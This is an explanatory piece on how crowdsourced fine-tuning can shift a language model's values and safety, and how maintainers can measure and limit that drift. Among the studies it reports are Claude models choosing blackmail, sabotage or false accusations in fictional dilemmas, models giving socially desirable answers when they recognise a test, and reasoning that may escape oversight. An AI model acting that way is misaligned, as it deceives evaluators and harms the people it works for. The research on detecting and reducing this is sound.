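Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a program can count the answers, but the format can change the result. *GYROval* (2026) reviews conflicting findings about this effect. Some researchers found that models' cultural leanings looked stronger when the models could answer freely, while Moore and colleagues found the two formats fairly consistent. In that study, however, most chat models were somewhat less consistent in open-ended answers, and a Japanese one was 57 per cent more consistent across a topic when it chose from a list.

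More seriously, a direct question can reveal what it tests. *GYROval* argues that explicit cues let a model recognise the value being tested and give a socially desirable answer. The model then appears to have a stable disposition, but its responses are less consistent when researchers test it with everyday requests. A model might agree in every release that honesty is important, yet help the son who wants to spare his mother in one release and lecture him in a later one. Most of a project's questions should therefore be ordinary requests, such as those of the two siblings.

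Testers should also vary details of their questions that don't affect the meaning. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that if such changes drastically alter a model's answers, researchers can't draw reliable conclusions about its values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) examines how the values a model favours vary with the length and type of its response. Aya's editors made answers 25 per cent longer on average, so a later model trained on edited answers might write more and so appear to have changed its values. Testers can reduce this risk by asking every release for answers of the same length.

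### Which stage of training sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the values of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models repeatedly during training. They use "value drift" for any change in expressed values during training, including an intended one. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from the PRISM conversations. They generated five open-ended answers to each question and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent.

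Researchers used two measures of drift. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two points in training. Drift time is the share of training steps that pass before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances most, and the dataset determined how. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 points. Nearly all the change came in the first 9 per cent of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point, but raised that of an answer supporting immigration by 15 points. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

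Neither dataset's makers set out to teach opinions about immigration. A community's maintainers could therefore change the political views the model expresses by switching to a different general instruction dataset, even if they saw the switch as a technical improvement and no contributor had submitted anything new.

Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and concluded that it caused little or no drift. Most of their results match that conclusion, but some changes were fairly large. On climate change, the training methods SimPO and PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 27 and 20 points, respectively.

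The researchers suspected the datasets were responsible, because the better and worse answers in each pair usually differed in style rather than values. They therefore created 9,453 requests with pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When training favoured answers that supported immigration, a third method, DPO, raised a model's support by 53 points, while SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. So volunteers could rank thousands of answers about diagnoses without affecting the model's norms much, if the answers all gave similar advice or the training method kept the model close to its starting point.

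Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released versions, which had gone through later stages as well. The results were very similar on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, and on 50,000 real user requests. The researchers warn that other model families may differ. Still, both studies suggest that a community worried about drift should focus mainly on its supervised examples.

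### Safety after several rounds of fine-tuning

Contributors who take turns fine-tuning one model may cause more damage than any of them would alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, fine-tuned two chat models on medicine, then law, then programming, with 5,000 harmless examples for each subject. They scored safety from 0 to 100 by averaging tests of refusals, truthfulness and freedom from social bias:

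| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all three subjects | 43.6 | 39.2 |
| Same, with 10% safety examples mixed in | 64.8 | 61.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 82.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general exam, only from 46.1 to 44.8. A project that relied on MMLU to approve releases would have missed most of the damage.

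SafeAnchor uses 500 examples to find the directions of change in an adapter's weights that matter most for safe behaviour, then restricts training in those directions. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen below 95 per cent of the original model's, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples. This retraining happened three times in 15 rounds of training. The method protects only behaviour that its examples represent, so a community that wanted to preserve a norm about diagnoses would have to include examples of it.

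Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that harmless examples weakened safety most when they had large gradients, meaning that they would strongly change the model's weights. These examples were often questions with one-word answers, to which a chat model would normally have given a longer reply.

After ordinary fine-tuning on four successive tasks, attempts to make the model Qwen3-4B misbehave succeeded 16.6 per cent of the time. Training on a random fifth of the examples lowered the rate to 11.8 per cent, and training only on those with moderate gradients lowered it to 6.0 per cent. Selecting examples by gradient needs no special safety data, which would suit a volunteer project.

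The filter could also make a model's norms harder to change on purpose. If the model usually avoids frank talk about death, the nurse's frank answers may have large gradients because they differ from what the model would have written. The filter could then discard examples the community had accepted to correct the model. Bach and colleagues did not test this, but a project could exempt examples it had approved for that purpose.

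### Twenty small losses

Suppose a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, and its maintainers accept a new release if it keeps at least 98 per cent of the previous release's refusals. If every release just meets the rule, the refusals fall like this:

| Accepted releases | Refusals left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 98% |
| 2 | 480 | 96% |
| 3 | 471 | 94% |
| 10 | 409 | 82% |
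| 20 | 334 | 67% |

The last figure is 0.98 to the power of 20. Every release passed, but the model lost a third of its refusals. If the maintainers had also required each release to keep 95 per cent of the original model's refusals, or 475, they would have rejected the third release.

Comparing each release with a fixed reference also makes the loss easier to see. If a model refuses about 400 of the 500 requests, that count might rise or fall by up to nine or so by chance when testers repeat the test. The next permitted loss is only eight refusals, so maintainers comparing two neighbouring releases could easily dismiss it as chance, but they could hardly dismiss a fall of 100 from the original.

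Even SafeAnchor's good results would not be enough if losses continued at the same rate. Llama kept 93.2 per cent of its original safety score after three subjects. If each subject caused the same proportional loss, Llama kept about 97.7 per cent of its score each time, and would have about 63 per cent of the original left after twenty subjects. SafeAnchor's comparison with the original model should trigger repairs before then, but it checks only refusals, while the safety score also covers truthfulness and bias.

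Real losses may be less regular. Bach and colleagues cite research in which a model's safety held up under small changes to its weights and then collapsed abruptly. A project might therefore see ten good releases followed by a very bad one. To get some warning, testers can change the weights in random directions and measure how much change the model tolerates before it becomes unsafe.

Unlike the refusals in this example, norms on contested subjects can move either way, and some of the changes may cancel out. If each release randomly makes the model's advice one point more or less candid, after 20 releases it will typically be about 4.5 points from where it started. If every release moves it the same way, it will be 20 points away. A steady inflow of like-minded contributors is therefore more worrying than a mixed group whose balance varies from release to release.

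*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, the study of family trees on Hugging Face, found that when models differed from their parents in some trait, the changes in that trait overwhelmingly ran in one direction. But it mainly traced licences, languages and tasks, which are not values, so it can't show whether later generations of models give different moral advice. Researchers would have to run the models to find out.

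### When trained values carry over

A test of a few hundred questions covers very few of the situations a model will meet. It is a good guide to the model's values only if behaviour on the test carries over to other situations, and Anthropic's 2026 research shows that this depends on how developers train the model.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from choosing blackmail, sabotage or false accusations in fictional dilemmas. They first trained a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but the rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

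The next dataset was small, and in it the user, rather than the AI, faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. It worked about as well as a dataset of scenarios 28 times as large, and the model also did better on a broader audit. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

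The nurse could apply this by explaining in each example why a patient might want to know the truth, instead of only telling the family what to do. The model might then handle a question about dementia better even if all the examples were about cancer. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues did not study norms that reasonable people disagree about. They also worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models, and warn that other organisations may get different results.

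Their experiments also show that a test can become less informative when a model is trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did. If a community published all its drift questions, contributors might submit good answers to them, and the scores would then stay steady while the model's advice changed elsewhere. Maintainers should keep some questions secret and never train on them.

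In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues were describing the techniques that had worked best. A community should still assume that a new norm affects the model's behaviour only narrowly until it has tested the model on questions unlike the training examples. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

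The same examples can also have different effects depending on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then fine-tuned them. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on those documents. A project that moves its reviewed dataset to a newer base model should therefore repeat all its tests, even if the examples haven't changed.

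### Ways to limit drift

The most reliable protection against accumulated damage is to train every release from the same base model on the whole reviewed dataset, as InstructLab planned to do. The twentieth release is then one round of fine-tuning away from the base instead of 20, so small losses in the weights can't build up. The dataset can still drift. If the nurse's side supplied 10 of 20 examples about diagnoses in the first release and 40 of 50 in the twentieth, its share would have risen from 50 to 80 per cent, but maintainers can count those examples and decide whether they want that balance.

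Replaying earlier data, as LAB does between its training phases, takes less compute when a project continues from its latest model. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats lost safety as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods for helping models retain old skills. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that mixing in some safety examples helps but is far from enough, since Llama's score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8.

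Maintainers could instead add a final safety stage before each release. This makes sense for refusals that nearly everyone accepts, since contributors would not have to repair damage they never noticed. But preference training may change little if the preferred and rejected answers express similar values, as Bhatia and colleagues found. A narrow set of examples may also fix only the cases it resembles. On contested subjects, a final stage would also let maintainers override norms that contributors had agreed on.

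Maintainers need fixed tests to tell whether the other remedies have worked, but the tests don't repair anything themselves. A project that has the resources should combine them with retraining from the base model. One that doesn't should compare each new version with the original and use replay when the scores fall, much as SafeAnchor does for refusals. The maintainers also need to decide in advance how large a change will block a release, because after months of work they will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

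### Removing a contribution

If drift comes from a particular contributor, the easiest place to remove it is the dataset. With good records, a maintainer can find and delete everything from one account in minutes. The maintainer must also look for material derived from those contributions, such as translations, edited versions (which Aya published beside the originals), and synthetic examples that a teacher model generated from the contributor's seeds.

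It is harder to remove a trait when nobody knows who introduced it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning data to remove examples that show an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or confusion about dates, often works surprisingly poorly. Deleting all of a contributor's examples also removes those in which the trait isn't visible. But if other people's examples teach the same trait, the model will probably still learn it.

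Deleting examples has no effect on a model that has already learned from them. Training adjusts many weights in response to each batch of examples, and later training builds on the adjusted weights, so no separate part of the model contains the nurse's advice. To be sure of removing it, maintainers have to retrain from a version that predates the nurse's contributions. That takes one new training run if each release started from the base model. If each release continued from the last and the nurse joined in the third, they would have to repeat 18 rounds to rebuild the twentieth. They could suppress the advice through further training with less computation, but they would have to test whether it still appeared in other wordings.

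After a merge, a maintainer can subtract the nurse's task vector or run the merge again without it, depending on the merging method. Neither is enough if somebody fine-tuned the merged model afterwards. That fine-tuning adjusted a model that included the nurse's work, so the later changes may behave differently without it or reproduce some of its effects. The doctor's model might also descend from an earlier merge that included the nurse's, so some of the nurse's influence would remain but be attributed to the doctor. The maintainer would have to test the repaired model as a new one.

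Going back to an earlier release is simpler than any of this, if the project kept the weights. But it discards everyone's later work and can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or merged into other models.

### What crowdsourced projects have measured

No crowdsourced project appears to have published value measurements across its releases. InstructLab had only one community release, and its planned tests covered knowledge, skills and general quality. OpenAssistant's team gave a model political questionnaires but did not publish results across successive models. Cohere's researchers tested Aya models for harmful answers in several languages, but they did so to compare training methods, not to track releases. The evidence for drift in community models therefore comes from laboratory experiments, mostly on refusals.

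Researchers could run a fairly cheap first test with OpenAssistant's two published datasets. They could fine-tune the same base model several times on each dataset and ask every version the 550 questions from *Value Drifts*, along with the siblings' requests in several languages. If models trained on the second dataset consistently gave different advice from those trained on the first, the later contributions would have changed the model's norms. The researchers could then read the added conversations to find which ones were responsible, and check the project's guidelines to see whether anyone had decided on the change.
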